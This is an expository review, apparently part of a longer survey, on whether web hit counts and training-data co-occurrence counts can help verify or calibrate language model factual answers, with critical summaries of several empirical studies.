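A search for the exact phrase misses two of the three pages that state the fact. In a list of neighbours, only the first country comes directly after "borders", so a page that lists all nine of Germany's neighbours might add a hit for Denmark and none for the other eight.

Searching for "Germany" and "Austria" together finds every page that states a given fact about the two countries, but the hit count would be the same for "Germany defeated Austria" as for "Germany trades with Austria".

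The unquoted statement falls between the two. It finds the list of neighbours but misses the page that uses "frontier", and it also matches the page about travel restrictions. A search engine that included related words would find the "frontier" page, but would probably match more irrelevant pages too.

Even the exact phrase can match a denial. "Neither Belgium nor Germany borders Italy" is true, yet it contains the phrase "Germany borders Italy".

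Singhania and colleagues searched Bing for whole statements. Many true statements about which elements a compound contains got zero hits, which suggests that Bing matched the statements fairly strictly. Under loose matching, one page with the compound, the element and the word for the relation anywhere in its text would have been enough for a hit.

Searching for many exact wordings and adding up the counts would recover some missed pages. Kilgarriff calculates that Keller and Lapata needed 36 queries to cover the forms of "fulfil obligation", including past tenses, plurals and articles. Google then allowed 1,000 automated queries a day, enough for 27 such pairs. The total also includes a page twice if it contains two of the wordings.

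### What zero hits can mean

A true fact can have no hits because nobody happened to write it in the words of the query. Suppose n pages state a fact, and each has a probability w of using the exact phrase. If the pages are independent, the chance of zero hits is

P(zero hits) = (1 − w)ⁿ

If w is 1 in 1,000, the chance of zero hits is 0.00005 for a fact stated on 10,000 pages, 0.37 for one on 1,000 pages, and 0.90 for one on 100 pages. If 95% of false statements also get zero hits, the likelihood ratio of that result for the fact on 100 pages is 0.90/0.95, or 0.95. Zero hits is therefore almost no evidence against that fact, but filtering would still reject it.

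Keller and Lapata's data show how much a zero count depends on the collection searched. Of the 270 word pairs that occurred in the British corpus, 76 were absent from the American news collection, even though the American collection was 3.5 times as large. All 270 had hits on Google.

The other 270 pairs were random combinations of words that never occurred together in the British corpus, including oddities such as "naughty protocol". The news collection had no examples of 236 of these pairs, but Google had hits for all but seven of the 270. A filter that kept everything with a hit count above zero would have accepted 97% of the random pairs. So the same rule can be too strict for an obscure fact worded unusually and far too lenient for a short phrase made of common words.

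### Why a mention may not support a fact

Keller and Lapata compared hit counts with human ratings of plausibility rather than truth, which makes their results less encouraging for fact-checking. BERT's wrong answers for Germany's neighbours, such as Italy and Hungary, are plausible too. A score that tracks plausibility could rule out "Germany borders Tuesday" but do little to distinguish Italy from Austria, which does border Germany.

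The words on a page may also be related differently than they are in the query. The query "fund membrane" matched the sentence "Green grants fund membrane technology", in which "fund" is a verb. Search engines also ignored punctuation, so "hungry prey" matched a passage in which one sentence ended with "hungry" and the next began with "Prey". Pages about the use of French in Algeria cause the same problem for triples.

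Other pages repeat a false claim to correct it, like the one MULDER found about John Glenn. Still others state something that was true when they were written. Kazakhstan renamed its capital Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed it back to Astana in 2022. Pages written between those changes still match "the capital of Kazakhstan is Nur-Sultan", because nobody has much reason to update an old news story. A count over the whole web therefore mixes evidence from different dates, while a database usually needs the current fact.

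When a name is ambiguous, a search can count true statements about the wrong subject. "Georgia borders Florida" is true of the US state but not the country. Singhania and colleagues tested both countries and states, so the same query could be right for one relation and wrong for another. Adding "country" to the query might help, but it would also exclude pages that never use the word.

Copying can turn one source into many hits. Van den Bosch and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that about a third of web pages were duplicates and another 8% or so were spam. Search engines remove some duplicates, but an article that rewrites another in different words would probably still count as a separate hit, even if its writer did no independent research.

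### Can a model's errors come back as hits?

Text written by language models can create the same problem without anyone copying a page. Suppose people use a model to write 10,000 travel articles, and 1% of them state that Germany borders Italy. If a search engine indexes those articles, the false statement gains about 100 hits that all come from one model. Anyone who later uses hit counts to check the model's answers will find apparent support for its mistake. Filtering is especially vulnerable because a false answer can pass if just one indexed page contains the right wording.

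Pages written by one model can appear to confirm a different model's error, because two models that learned from similar text may share a misconception. If developers then train a new model on those pages, the error can raise both the wrong answer's hit count and the probability the new model gives it.

This feedback was less of a danger for BERT, which doesn't generate articles. For current models, you can't tell from a hit count how much of the support is circular, because the count includes pages regardless of who or what wrote them. Restricting a search to pages from before language models were widely used would remove most of the circular evidence, but it would also remove recent facts, and the dates on web pages aren't always reliable.

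### Search interfaces after 2025

Nobody can now repeat the 2023 test through the public interface it used, because Microsoft retired the Bing Search APIs for both new and existing users on August 11, 2025. PPC Land (2025) reports that developers had three months' notice. According to Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* (2025), large customers such as the search engine DuckDuckGo were expected to keep their access.

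The old Bing Search APIs returned a "totalEstimatedMatches" field with each set of results, which is the number a hit-count method needs. Microsoft recommends Grounding with Bing Search as a replacement, but it isn't a direct substitute because its purpose is to supply web data to a language model while the model writes a response.

Google's equivalent, the Custom Search JSON API, no longer accepts new customers and will end on January 1, 2027, according to Google's *Custom Search JSON API* page. *Google Kills Custom Search API on Jan 1, 2027* (2026) reports that the API's output includes an estimated total in a field called "totalResults". Existing users can search the whole web until the same date, but new search engines built with the service can search only chosen websites, according to Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine* announcement. Google offers another service for searching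 its full index, but customers have to apply for it, and Heise online's *Google is discontinuing its free web search index for developers* reports that it has no public prices.

People can still look up some counts by hand. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Tests Moving About Results Count Within Tools Menu* (2025) describes how to find the number under "Tools" on Google's results page. But the site's *Google Explains Why Its Hiding Results Count In Search* reports that Google has also tested removing the number.

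Looking up counts by hand is impractical for a test of this size. Checking about 120 candidates once for each of 50 subjects in each of seven relations takes about 42,000 queries. An existing customer of Google's API could run these in five days for about $210, if they finished before the service closed. Repeating the queries on another day to measure the error would double the cost.

Even then, the result would be a new test of Google's counts, since nobody can query Bing's index as it stood in 2023. Researchers would also need to publish the exact queries, including any quotation marks, along with the dates and the counts. Kilgarriff argued in 2007 that researchers should download and index large parts of the web themselves, which would let others repeat a count on the same pages.

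## Observational studies of co-occurrence and what models know

Counting in a fixed collection of documents avoids the instability of search engine hit counts. For some language models, researchers can count in the model's training text and check how closely its answers follow the number of documents that mention a subject and an object together. The closer the match, the less a search engine with similar pages can add to the model's own probabilities.

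### Wrong answers that often appear with the subject

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, compared answers with co-occurrence counts for three sizes of GPT-Neo and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. All four models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. The facts came from LAMA and covered 41 relations, including borders, instruments and languages.

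For each subject and possible object, Kang and Choi counted the documents in the Pile that contained both. They didn't check whether a document stated the relation. Dividing by the number of documents that contain the subject gives the object's share:

share = documents with both subject and object / documents with the subject

All four models were less accurate on facts with lower shares. The larger models got more facts right, but their accuracy also fell as the share fell. The same pattern held for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although the Pile is only a stand-in for their training text.

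Co-occurrence counts alone gave the right answer for about 60% of facts, roughly as many as GPT-J got right. Kang and Choi limited the options to objects that are correct for some subject in the same relation, then chose the one with the highest count. They removed the subject's other correct objects before scoring, so this result doesn't show how well counts would identify every correct answer when there are several, such as Germany's nine neighbours.

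The paper illustrates the danger of relying on counts with a hypothetical model that names Toronto as the capital of Canada, because Toronto appears with Canada more often than Ottawa does. GPT-J's real mistakes included these:

| Fact | Correct object (documents) | GPT-J's answer (documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Mitchell's birthplace | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Country of origin of *La Promesse* | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) |
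| Yutaka Abe's place of death | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |
| Owner of Bell Labs | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |

In 38% of GPT-J's mistakes, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the correct object did. This figure rose from 15% when the correct object's share was between a half and one to 95% when its share was below 1/64. Part of the increase is arithmetic, because almost any wrong answer will have a higher count than an object that rarely appears with the subject. But GPT-J's wrong answers weren't random, since their share averaged 26% even when the correct object's share was about 1%.

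These figures don't prove that co-occurrence caused the mistakes. London appears in documents about many people, so GPT-J may give London a high probability as a birthplace whoever the subject is.

In the other 62% of mistakes, the correct object's count was at least as high as that of GPT-J's answer. If GPT-J was wrong about 40% of the time, as the comparison with the counts suggests, these cases make up about a quarter of all facts. The counts therefore contained some information that GPT-J's ranking lacked. But because the counts were no more accurate overall, choosing answers by count would also have overturned many of GPT-J's correct answers. Kang and Choi didn't test combining the counts with GPT-J's ranking.

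Further training on 70% of the facts, with the rest kept for testing, raised accuracy and nearly eliminated the differences between model sizes. All but the smallest model memorised most of the training facts, but they still did worse on those whose subject and object rarely appear together in the Pile.

To reduce this bias, Kang and Choi removed the training facts with the highest shares in each relation, and compared the result with removing the same number at random. With half the facts removed, GPT-J trained on the "debiased" set did better than GPT-J trained on the random set on rare facts from the original training set, and worse on common ones. This is largely because the debiased set kept the rare facts, while random removal discarded half of them. The two versions did about equally well on the test facts. A model can't work out where Yutaka Abe died from facts about other people,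 so training on the debiased set could help only with the rare facts in that set.

### Removing the documents and training again

Rare facts might be harder for models for some reason other than their rarity. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) tested this by deleting documents and training a new model. The models are now old, but few studies have tested the effect of counts so directly.

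Kandpal and colleagues used a program to match names in 2.1 terabytes of training text to entries in a database. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence as relevant. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

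Counts for a single name, such as Dante or Florence, would be easier to collect and also correlated with accuracy. But the correlation disappeared among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents. Single-name counts seem to have correlated with accuracy mainly because common names also appear together more often.

People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, but they had the necessary Wikipedia text in front of them. Their results show that these questions were no harder to answer with the text available, though they don't show whether the facts were as easy to remember.

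For the retraining test, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages called C4. They then chose 100 trivia questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted all the relevant documents, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those with few, because the first model had already answered most of them wrongly.

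The second model also had 30% fewer training steps, which may explain a little of the loss. Even so, the test is good evidence that the deleted documents helped the first model answer correctly. It doesn't show that counting those documents would improve on the model's probabilities, which the documents had already influenced.

A co-occurrence count is also only a rough measure of how many documents support an answer. Kandpal and colleagues read one document counted as relevant for each of 300 questions. They found that 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something useful. These documents were all for correct answers. Even if many documents mention both Germany and Italy, hardly any would support the false claim that the two countries are neighbours.

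The researchers discarded questions with no relevant documents because they assumed their program had missed a name. Their study therefore did not test whether a count of zero is a good reason to reject an answer.

They also estimated that BLOOM would need more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. They extrapolated this from one family of models, and developers have since improved models in ways other than adding parameters. But Shah and Kathrotia (2026) report in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that models still fail on rarely mentioned facts, even though larger models do better on average.

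The most relevant result for hit counts may be Kandpal and colleagues' comparison of five text collections. They ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each collection, and the rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.97. A search engine's index would probably give a similar ranking, so an accurate web count may largely repeat the count in a model's training text. But the comparison covers only correct answers to different questions. Re-ranking depends on the counts for correct and incorrect answers to the same question, which might differ more between collections.

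### How much of the count a model learns

Even if web counts match training counts, a model may not have learned them. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Generalization v.s. Memorization* with Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile. They paired related phrases from questions and their correct answers, and estimated how often the answer phrase appears in documents that contain the question phrase. They correlated these estimates with the probabilities the models gave to the answer phrases.

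Trivia questions had the strongest correlation of the four tasks, ahead of translation, exam questions and mathematics. Trivia was also the only task where the correlation grew with model size. So for facts, a larger model's probability may already contain more of the information in a count.

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, studied single names instead of pairs. They used two OLMo models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, whose 7.4 trillion tokens of training text are public. They sampled 5,000 entities from Wikidata in each of five categories: people, places, organisations, works of art and products. They defined a name's exposure as the number of times it and its unambiguous alternatives appeared in the training text. The main test used the 200 names with the lowest and the 200 with the highest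 exposure in each category, or 2,000 in all.

The researchers measured popularity in three ways:

- **Page views:** the number of visits to the Wikipedia page from July 2015 to the end of 2024.
- **Scores:** the average of three ratings by the model, from 0 to 1,000.
- **Comparisons:** a ranking based on the model's choice of the more popular name in each pair, with three attempts per pair.

The table shows how well each measure's ranking correlated with exposure, averaged over the five categories.

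| Measure | All names | Low exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| Scores, 7B model | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| Scores, 32B model | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| Comparisons, 7B model | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| Comparisons, 32B model | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

The correlations in the first column are high partly because the test left out names with middling exposure. A measure that ranked every high-exposure name above every low-exposure one, but ordered the names within each group at random, would have a correlation of 0.75. The other two columns are more informative, and suggest that the models rank common names by exposure fairly well, but rare names only roughly.

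Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow exposure more closely than Wikipedia popularity. Their table doesn't establish this, because it compares every measure with exposure but never compares the models' judgments with page views. They also didn't check whether any of the facts were true. Their results do suggest that a model can be biased toward common names before a search engine adds its own bias.

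### Bacteria and Google result counts

*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (Münch, Safaei and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research in Germany, used actual search counts. The researchers asked 22 models to rate their knowledge of 3,884 bacterial species as limited, moderate or extensive, or to answer "NA" for species they didn't recognise. They then compared the ratings with the number of Google results for each species' exact name. *Escherichia coli* had 118 million results and *Qipengyuania xiamenensis* had four. Because the counts vary so widely, even twofold errors would barely affect the species' ranking.

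The rank correlation between ratings and result counts was 0.704 for GPT-4 but only 0.362 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini rated its knowledge as extensive for 1,391 species, compared with 111 for GPT-4. The correlations exclude species that a model answered with "NA". GPT-4 gave that answer about twice as often as most of the other models, so the two correlations cover somewhat different sets of species.

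The ratings also modestly predicted accuracy. The models had to state traits such as a species' shape or whether it can move. Their balanced accuracy, which gives each possible answer equal weight, averaged 72.6% for species with limited ratings, 76.2% for moderate and 79.7% for extensive. Keeping only species with extensive ratings raised accuracy on Gram staining, a standard laboratory test, from 69.5% to 98.1%, but lowered accuracy on tolerance of extreme environments by 7 percentage points.

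Münch and colleagues compared result counts with ratings, and ratings with accuracy, but not result counts with accuracy. Correlations in the first two comparisons don't guarantee one in the third. They searched for the species' name alone, so the result count is the same whether the proposed trait is right or wrong. Such a count might help users decide how far to trust a model's answers about an obscure species or country, but it can't help them choose which answers to keep.

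Searching for a name could also detect some invented subjects. Given 200 made-up species names, GPT-5 nano rejected 99.5% of them, but a small Llama model rejected only 8%. A search would probably find few pages for the invented name "Solispira lumina". It would find many for another, "Amber Field", because those are ordinary English words.

### Counting the same evidence twice

If a model's probabilities and a search engine's hit counts both reflect how often names appear together, multiplying them counts that frequency twice. For example, suppose Kyoto and Tokyo are the only options for Yutaka Abe's place of death, and the model's probabilities are exactly proportional to the document counts of 14 and 43. Kyoto gets 0.25 and Tokyo, the wrong answer, gets 0.75. If the web hit counts have the same proportions, multiplying by them and rescaling changes the probabilities to 0.10 and 0.90, which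 raises confidence in the wrong answer by 15 points without any new evidence.

More generally, if f is the frequency behind both numbers, then

probability × hit count ∝ f × f = f²

Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them is the same as halving the temperature, so the order of the answers doesn't change. Bayes' rule would not change the probabilities in this case, because for any one subject, candidates with the same score would have the same count whether they were true or false. Dividing the hit count by the model's rank, as Singhania's thesis proposes, also exaggerates the difference, giving Kyoto a share of 0.14 and Tokyo 0.86.

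Real models don't follow counts this closely, but there is evidence that their confidence partly follows them. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, put factual questions to four models, including GPT-5. For each question, they took the names in it and in the model's usual answer, and divided the number of Wikipedia articles containing both by the number containing either. When this overlap was higher, the models rated their confidence higher and gave the same answer more often over ten attempts.

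For the two smaller models, the researchers also tested methods for detecting wrong answers, including some based on the models' own probabilities. In the 20% of questions with the most overlap, most methods did barely better than chance. A co-occurrence count would be high for both right and wrong answers in that group, so it would distinguish them poorly.

Questions with high overlap may differ from the rest in other ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment with invented people. They varied how reliably a person's surname predicted details such as birthplace, then trained new models on the resulting biographies. The stronger the link, the harder it was to detect the models' false answers about people who weren't in the training text. This shows that a misleading pattern can make false answers harder to detect, although a link between surnames and birthplaces isn't quite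 the same as two names often appearing together.

### Rare facts that the model has missed

A count is more useful when the web contains a fact that the model has failed to learn. Suppose the model gives Tokyo a probability of 0.75 and Kyoto 0.25, but a search for the full statement finds 10 pages for Tokyo and 60 for Kyoto. Multiplying each probability by its page count and rescaling gives Kyoto 0.67, so the correct answer ranks first.

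The pages found by a search might be newer than the model, or its developers might have left them out of the training text. The model may also have failed to learn a fact that was in its training text. BLOOM got about three-quarters of its answers wrong on questions with around ten relevant documents, even though some of those documents probably contained the answer. A search for the full statement also includes the relation between Abe and Tokyo, which a count of documents mentioning both leaves out.

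A hit count is useful to the extent that it differs from the count expected from the model's probability. If candidates with a probability of 0.25 usually have about 20 hits, then 20 hits for Kyoto add almost nothing, while 60 may be good evidence. The higher count is good evidence only if true candidates exceed the expected count more often than false ones do, and checking this requires answers already marked right or wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) found modest gains from adding phrase counts to a model's log-probabilities, but they counted phrases in the question or the answer, not the two together.

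The facts a model is most likely to have missed also tend to appear on the fewest pages. If only 14 pages state where Abe died, a search for the exact statement might well find none of them, and filtering would then reject Kyoto. Searching for just the two names would find the pages but also bring back the bias towards Tokyo that the search was meant to correct.

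## Trained confidence estimators that combine probability with counts

Given enough labelled answers, a small classifier can learn how much weight to give a count alongside the model's probability. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) trained such classifiers for questions about who directed a film, who performed a song, and where a basketball player was born.

The questions came from Wikidata and covered 10,964 films, 2,157 songs and 13,309 players. Six models answered them: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and four Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right name. ChatGPT got 94% of the directors right, while the smallest Qwen2.5 model got 4% of the birthplaces right.

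Ni and colleagues defined confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens, which tends to be high for long names. Suppose a wrong name has four tokens. The first has a probability of 0.3, and the other three have 0.99 each because the start of the name makes the rest easy to predict. The probability of the whole name is the product of the four, 0.29, but the average is 0.82. This definition probably explains part of the overconfidence in the study, where wrong answers had an average confidence of 0.765.

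For each answer, the researchers counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the answer and the film, song or player in the question. They also measured how popular each name was on its own by counting the Wikipedia language editions that cover it.

### Popular wrong answers

Ni and colleagues conclude that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the correct ones, or to appear more often with the subject of the question. The evidence is strong for birthplaces and weaker for film directors. If wrong answers came at random from the same pool as correct ones, about half would be more popular than the correct answer. For the five models other than ChatGPT, 48% to 64% of wrong answers about directors and 69% to 79% of those about birthplaces were more popular.

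The directors ChatGPT named incorrectly were mostly obscure, with a median of 5 language editions, compared with 21 for the correct directors. The birthplaces it named incorrectly had a median of 186 language editions, compared with 75 for the correct ones. Its 8,667 wrong answers about players included only about 1,150 different cities.

Wrong answers seldom had higher co-occurrence counts than correct answers, except for birthplaces. In only 5% to 10% of the same five models' errors about directors, the wrong director appeared with the film in more articles than the right one. The figure was 9% to 16% for performers and 33% to 47% for birthplaces.

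Among wrong answers about films and songs, confidence also rose with the co-occurrence count. After Ni and colleagues adjusted for the popularity of the subject and the answer, the rank correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.66. For birthplaces, they ranged from −0.10 to 0.04. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the correlations for films and songs were no weaker at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion.

So the count and the confidence share some errors, but correct answers still had much higher counts. The median for correct directors was 9 to 24 articles, depending on the model, compared with 0 to 2 for wrong ones. The difference remained among answers with similar confidence. When Ni and colleagues sorted each open model's answers into four confidence groups, correct directors had higher average counts in every group, by 10 to 16 articles across the models. The gap was 12 to 32 articles for performers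 but only 2 to 4 for birthplaces.

### What the counts improved

The classifier was a neural network with three hidden layers and about 11,000 parameters. It estimated the probability that an answer was correct from the model's confidence and one or more counts. Ni and colleagues trained a separate network for each model and kind of question on half of the answers, and tested it on the other half. If a model's accuracy was below 25% or above 75%, they first discarded enough answers to make correct and incorrect ones equally common.

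The researchers trained another network of the same design on the confidence alone, to separate the effect of the counts from that of training on labelled answers. The table compares both networks with standard rescaling methods, with results averaged over all the models and questions. "Right decisions" is the share of answers that each method correctly accepts or rejects, using the cutoff that worked best on the training half.

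| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.356 | 0.322 | 0.839 | 77.1% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.204 | 0.227 | 0.839 | 77.1% |
| Platt scaling | 0.105 | 0.172 | 0.839 | 77.1% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.038 | 0.156 | 0.837 | 77.1% |
| Network, confidence only | 0.052 | 0.158 | 0.840 | 77.1% |
| Network, confidence and co-occurrence | 0.050 | 0.123 | 0.877 | 82.6% |

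Rescaling accounts for nearly all of the improvement in calibration. The network without counts cuts ECE from 0.356 to 0.052, and adding the co-occurrence count lowers it to 0.050. The 0.002 difference comes from a single random split of the data and is too small to mean anything. Isotonic regression, which doesn't use counts, does better than either network. The paper's abstract misleadingly attributes the whole reduction from 0.356 to 0.050 to popularity.

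Counts improve discrimination rather than calibration. AUROC barely changes when the network gets only the confidence, but rises from 0.840 to 0.877 when it also gets the count. This means that the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer ranked in the wrong order falls from 16% to 12%. The Brier score also improves, from 0.158 to 0.123. Since ECE hardly changes, this improvement must come mainly from better separation of correct and incorrect answers.

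An invented example shows how a count can help without changing ECE. Of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.95, 60 are correct. A network that gets only the confidence has to give all 100 the same score, and 0.60 is perfectly calibrated. Half of the answers have high counts, and 45 of those 50 are correct, compared with 15 of the 50 with low counts. A network that also gets the counts can score the high-count answers at 0.90 and the low-count ones at 0.30. ECE is zero in both cases, but the counts raise AUROC from 0.50 to 0.81 and lower the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.15.

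The gain in discrimination was about the same when Ni and colleagues kept the original mix of correct and incorrect answers. Adding the count raised AUROC from 0.835 to 0.876 and the share of correct decisions from 86.3% to 89.7%. Judging by the models' accuracies, always choosing the more common outcome would have been right about 77% of the time. Calibration got slightly worse, with ECE rising from 0.031 to 0.041.

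These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, whose detectors did barely better than chance on answers that overlapped most with the question, because those detectors didn't use the overlap as an input. A count can cast doubt on a confident answer that rarely appears with the subject, but it is less useful for choosing among answers that all appear with it often. For example, among the song answers in which Llama 3 was most confident, correct and wrong performers had almost identical average counts.

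The test also favours counts in ways that a test using web search would not. Most of the films have their own Wikipedia articles, which normally name the director. If the count is zero, even that article probably doesn't mention the person the model named, so the count works almost like looking up the answer. Ni and colleagues also removed film and song questions if the subject's name or the model's answer occurred more than 6,000 times, because such names are often ambiguous. This filter and the removal of empty answers excluded about 13% of the film questions and 32% to 44% of the song questions, depending on the model.

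### Birthplaces

The gains were much smaller for birthplaces than for films and songs. This table shows the share of correct decisions for each kind of question.

| Information used | Films | Songs | Birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 81.9% | 80.7% | 68.7% |
| Co-occurrence | 87.6% | 87.3% | 62.0% |
| Confidence and subject's popularity | 83.2% | 81.8% | 68.7% |
| Confidence and answer's popularity | 82.7% | 81.9% | 71.6% |
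| Confidence and co-occurrence | 89.5% | 88.4% | 69.9% |
| Confidence and all three | 91.4% | 88.0% | 71.8% |
| Confidence and the model's own estimates of all three | 83.5% | 83.6% | 70.0% |

For films and songs, the co-occurrence count alone does better than the model's confidence. For birthplaces it does worse, and adding it to the confidence gains only 1.2 points. One reason is that few articles mention both a player and the player's birthplace. For ChatGPT, the median count was three articles for correct answers and one for wrong ones. Articles about players also name the cities where they played, so an article that mentions both a player and a city may have nothing to do with where the player was born.

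The popularity of the city was more useful, but in different ways for different models. Llama 3's correct birthplaces were better-known cities than its wrong ones, with medians of 191 and 149 language editions, while ChatGPT's correct birthplaces were less well known than its wrong ones, with medians of 132 and 186. A network trained separately for each model can learn either pattern, whereas a fixed rule that favours well-known cities would not suit both models.

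### New models and new kinds of question

Labelling answers for every model and relation takes effort, so Ni and colleagues tested whether a network trained on one set of answers would work on another. They kept the original mix of correct and incorrect answers.

| Source of the training answers | ECE without counts | ECE with counts | AUROC without counts | AUROC with counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
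| Same model, same kind of question | 0.031 | 0.041 | 0.835 | 0.876 |
| Different model, same kind of question | 0.114 | 0.106 | 0.830 | 0.861 |
| Same model, different kind of question | 0.137 | 0.147 | 0.828 | 0.845 |

Calibration transfers poorly, with or without counts. A network trained on answers from a model that is usually right will be overconfident about answers from one that is usually wrong. The gain in discrimination from adding the count transfers better, with AUROC rising by 0.041 when the training and test answers are similar, by 0.031 for a new model, and by 0.017 for a new kind of question.

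The same count can be high for one relation and low for another, which may explain the smaller gain for new kinds of question. Five shared articles is many for a player and a city but few for a film and its director. Someone adding a new relation to a database could therefore reuse an existing network to rank the candidates, but would need new labelled answers to get trustworthy probabilities.

Popular answers are sometimes less likely to be right than obscure ones. In the multiple-choice questions of *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), models were about equally confident whether they chose obscure or popular options (0.54 to 0.59), but they were right 45% of the time with obscure options and 3% of the time with popular ones. When the right answer was "None of the Above", they chose it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time. An accuracy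 of 3% is far worse than guessing, so popular options must have been wrong unusually often in this test. A network trained on these answers would learn to distrust popular names and then do badly on the song questions, where the correct performers tended to be the more popular ones.

### The model's own estimates of popularity

Ni and colleagues also asked each model to estimate the popularity and co-occurrence figures itself, which avoids the need for a text collection. Using all three estimates raised the share of correct decisions from 77.1% to 79.0%, less than a third of the gain from the real figures, which raised it to 83.7%. For ChatGPT's answers about films, the estimates lowered the share from 78.6% to 75.2%. This may be partly because models rank rare names only roughly by exposure, as Mozafari and colleagues found.

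A model's internal activations may contain a better estimate than the one it writes down. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) asked models who wrote each of 9,108 academic papers. It then used Qwen3-32B's activations from just before the model began to answer to predict each paper's citation count. The predictions explained 62% of the variation in citations on a logarithmic scale, compared with 13% for predictions from the title alone.

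However, this estimate concerns the paper in the question, not the authors that the model proposes. In Ni and colleagues' test, knowing the popularity of the question's subject raised the share of correct decisions by less than a point. Activations are also available only for open models.

### Phrase counts in the training text

Zhang and colleagues could count phrases in their models' own training text because they used the RedPajama models (3 billion and 7 billion parameters), whose 1.3 trillion tokens of training text are public. Their index, called a suffix array, lists every position in the text in order of the words that follow it. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, and a search can find them by halving the list about 40 times.

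The questions came from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which require facts from memory, and CoQA, which supplies a passage containing the answer. For the questions, the researchers counted every run of one to five tokens, as well as key phrases that GPT-4o picked out or paraphrased. For the answers, they counted single tokens, pairs of tokens and the whole answer.

Counts were weak evidence of correctness without the model's probabilities. Question counts predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.6 on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, and had no clear relationship with accuracy on CoQA. Very common answers were often wrong, perhaps because the model had defaulted to stock phrases.

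CoQA was an exception, since answers that were common in the training text more often matched the correct answer exactly. The relationship weakened when Zhang and colleagues also accepted partial matches. Short, common phrases may be easier to match exactly.

The training text lacked 41% of the key phrases for TriviaQA and 55% of those for NQ-Open, including "completion of tower of london".

Zhang and colleagues then trained classifiers on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives the accuracy of three of them for the 7-billion-parameter model, with the standard deviation over five random splits. The decision trees apply at most three yes-or-no tests to each answer.

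| Questions | One cutoff on log-probability | Decision tree, log-probability only | Decision tree with counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.2% ± 1.8 | 77.3% ± 2.6 | 78.1% ± 2.6 |
| NQ-Open | 64.2% ± 12.6 | 58.8% ± 7.6 | 72.7% ± 5.7 |
| CoQA | 69.7% ± 1.2 | 71.2% ± 1.2 | 72.8% ± 1.0 |

On TriviaQA, adding hit counts raises the tree's accuracy by 0.8 points, well within the spread between splits. On NQ-Open, it raises accuracy by 14 points, but the tree without counts does worse than a single cutoff on the same log-probability, which suggests that it has overfitted. The tree with counts beats the cutoff by 8.5 points, but the cutoff's own accuracy varies by more than that between splits.

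The NQ-Open test sets also seem to have had only 33 answers each. All the average accuracies reported for this test are multiples of 1/165, as they would be for five test sets of that size. The 8.5-point gain would then amount to about three answers per test set.

Part of the gain may come from catching outputs that aren't answers. The model sometimes wrote "Q:", the label before each question in its prompt, instead of answering. One decision tree used the counts to isolate a group of 57 wrong answers, and all three examples that Zhang and colleagues give from this group are "Q:". A one-line rule could reject those outputs without an index of the training text. The classifiers with counts also received the log-probability of the question, which the others didn't, so the counts may not account for all of the remaining gain.

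When partly matching answers counted as correct, the 7-billion-parameter model's gain on NQ-Open was steadier. The best tree with raw counts reached 65.2% ± 2.3, compared with 50.9% for the cutoff. For the 3-billion-parameter model, however, the cutoff did better, reaching 58.5% compared with 55.9% for the best tree with raw counts. The counts may have been correcting a quirk of the larger model's output.

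### Counting pairs or separate phrases

The results probably differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. One of Zhang and colleagues' example questions is which two authors were responsible for the Communist Manifesto, published on February 21, 1848. They list five three-token phrases from it. "Manifesto", which the model splits into three tokens, occurs about 1.6 million times, and the other four phrases occur about 100,000 times in total. The average count therefore mostly measures how common the word "Manifesto" is.

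That average is the same whether the model answers "Marx and Engels" or "Lenin". A count for "Lenin" alone varies with the answer but not with the question. Only a count of documents that mention both the Communist Manifesto and Lenin depends on both the question and the answer, as correctness does.

Ni and colleagues tested all these kinds of count on the same answers, and their results support this explanation. Adding the subject's popularity to the model's confidence raised the share of right decisions by 0.8 points, adding the answer's popularity raised it by 1.7, and adding the co-occurrence count raised it by 5.5.

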